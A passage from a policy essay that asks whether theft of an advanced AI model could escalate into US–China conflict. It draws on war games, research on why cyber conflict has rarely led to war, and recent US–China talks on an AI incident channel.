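CSIS ran games to test how players respond to destructive cyberattacks. In one scenario, Iran's Revolutionary Guard breaches the Hoover Dam and kills thousands of people, and American intelligence is highly confident about who did it. Players gave mixed answers when asked at the end of each game whether they were at war. From these few games, CSIS (2025) expects players to choose a strong military response only if many people have died. It wants to run more games to separate the effects of the death toll, the confidence in attribution and the strength of the adversary. The theft of a model would kill nobody, and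 the suspect would probably be a major power, so a violent response seems less likely than in the Iranian scenario.

Intelligence Rising, an earlier game, lets several teams compete as governments and AI companies. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to be destabilising, and cybersecurity was often critical. Teams reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

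None of these exercises can show how likely a war is. In Two Moonshots, participants respond to scripted reports and discuss options that their simulated staffs present, so no Chinese team can surprise them. They recommend a course of action but do not face the consequences. The organisers also decide how much the players know, and a real government might never be as certain about attribution as the players were in the Hoover Dam game.

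The samples are also small. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in all. That is a lot for this kind of research but few for measuring how often officials would choose to escalate. Girven, of RAND, presents the games more modestly, as a source of structured feedback in a policy area that is still largely speculative. They are better for learning what officials would argue about than for predicting which side would prevail.

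### Why cyber conflict has rarely led to war

States have been breaking into each other's networks for decades, and no publicly known intrusion has started a war between them. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the incidents did little damage. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in Ukraine in the first years of the war that began in 2014, and found that the cyberattacks had little or no effect on the level of violence.

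In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan give several reasons why cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. Hackers need time to get into a network and can easily lose access, so a government may not have a suitable attack ready when it wants to retaliate. The effects are usually limited and temporary, and the government behind an attack can deny responsibility. Leaders can therefore use a cyber operation as a substitute for force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian systems instead.

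One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for a cyberattack, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

The public also seems reluctant to use military force in response to hacking. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed news reports of imaginary attacks to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Only cyberattacks that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. These results suggest that a president who responded mildly to a theft would not face overwhelming public pressure to go further, although the theft of a famous model might make people angrier than the experiments' subjects were.

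Nuclear weapons give leaders a much stronger reason for restraint. Nuclear-armed states have sometimes fought each other, as India and Pakistan did in 1999 and May 2025, but have kept the fighting limited. When Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed on their disputed border in June 2020, they used clubs and rocks, and at least 24 died, but neither side fired a shot. This record is encouraging but short, and a single failure would be catastrophic.

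Secrecy can also help contain a crisis. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones during the Korean War. American leaders knew but kept quiet, partly because they feared public pressure to expand the war. Both sides would also have reasons to hide the theft of an AI model. The victim would want to protect its intelligence sources and avoid embarrassment, and the thief would want to keep denying the theft. They could then negotiate without having to look tough in public.

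However, the theft might not stay secret. If the system was stolen from a private company, engineers, lawyers and investors would probably learn of it as well as officials, and any of them might tell a reporter. A government that had planned a quiet response could suddenly have to explain why it had done so little.

### Whether AI would change the record

Most of the cyber operations in these studies did limited damage, but AI could make future ones worse. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because human experts are scarce. A state with a capable model and enough compute could run thousands of copies instead of training more hackers. Attacks on power grids or hospitals might then kill people, and in the experiments it was deaths that turned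 public opinion towards retaliation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* claims that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but "not yet" out of it, and of the paper's claims, this one best fits the historical record.

AI could also leave less time to correct mistakes. In 1998, investigators had weeks to find the teenagers. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, the United States or China might have minutes to judge whether the other government was attacking, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). There might also be more suspects, because AI could give criminal groups skills that only the best intelligence agencies have had.

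Overconfidence may be a greater danger than fear. In 2023, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported on a war game with 580 players. Some players could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not lead players to use nuclear weapons first, but players who trusted their own hacking ability were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable players sometimes gave subordinates or machines the authority to launch, which could make accidents more likely. A government that believed a stolen model could disable its rival's weapons might also become more willing to attack, even if the model could not disable them reliably.

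In a collection written with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of technological ambiguity before AGI, when governments are more likely to miscalculate. After a theft during that period, both governments might have to guess what the model could do and how much power had changed hands.

But some reasons for restraint do not depend on the hackers' skill. A nuclear war would be just as destructive, and both governments would still benefit from being able to deny their actions. AI seems more likely to weaken the old restraints than to remove them, and it would probably do most harm in a crisis where officials had to judge an unfamiliar attack quickly.

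### The channels between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but it can help in a crisis only if officials answer. In April 2001, after the collision near Hainan, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

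American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and the two governments returned to the subject after Trump and Xi met in May 2026. In September they made AI part of their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described plans that month for an alert system that would let either country flag AI incidents that threatened national security.

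After a three-day summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments said on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details.

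By mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. They had also not announced a separate date for the November dialogue. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

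Descriptions of the channel do not mention theft. Bessent said it would let each government warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. A stolen model might technically qualify, but such a warning is meant to tell the other side about a danger it does not know about. If the victim used the channel to report a theft to the suspected thief, it would be making an accusation that the suspect would have strong reason to deny.

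The channel could still help contain the crisis afterwards. The victim could use it to explain that a cyber operation was aimed at one stolen file and was not the start of a war, though the thief might not believe this and would learn where to look. If the thief lost control of a copy, it could warn the victim that the resulting attacks were not deliberate. Such a warning would be easier to send if the governments had agreed beforehand that an alert was not an admission of guilt. The planned military memorandum might be more useful for explaining ship and aircraft movements around Taiwan.

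Reformers often take the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers in 1987, and that they still operate around the clock. Their staff mostly exchange routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so each side gets used to hearing from the other when nothing is wrong. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could practise on minor incidents long before either had to use such a channel in a crisis over a stolen AI system.

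Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both sides kept to it, the agreement would make an AI system less likely to start a major military operation by itself, but a president could still order one in response to a theft.

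Trump and Xi may also prefer to keep spying out of their meetings. Allegations of spying involving a Chinese national and the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia did not come up in their talks in Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders still have tariffs to settle and are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
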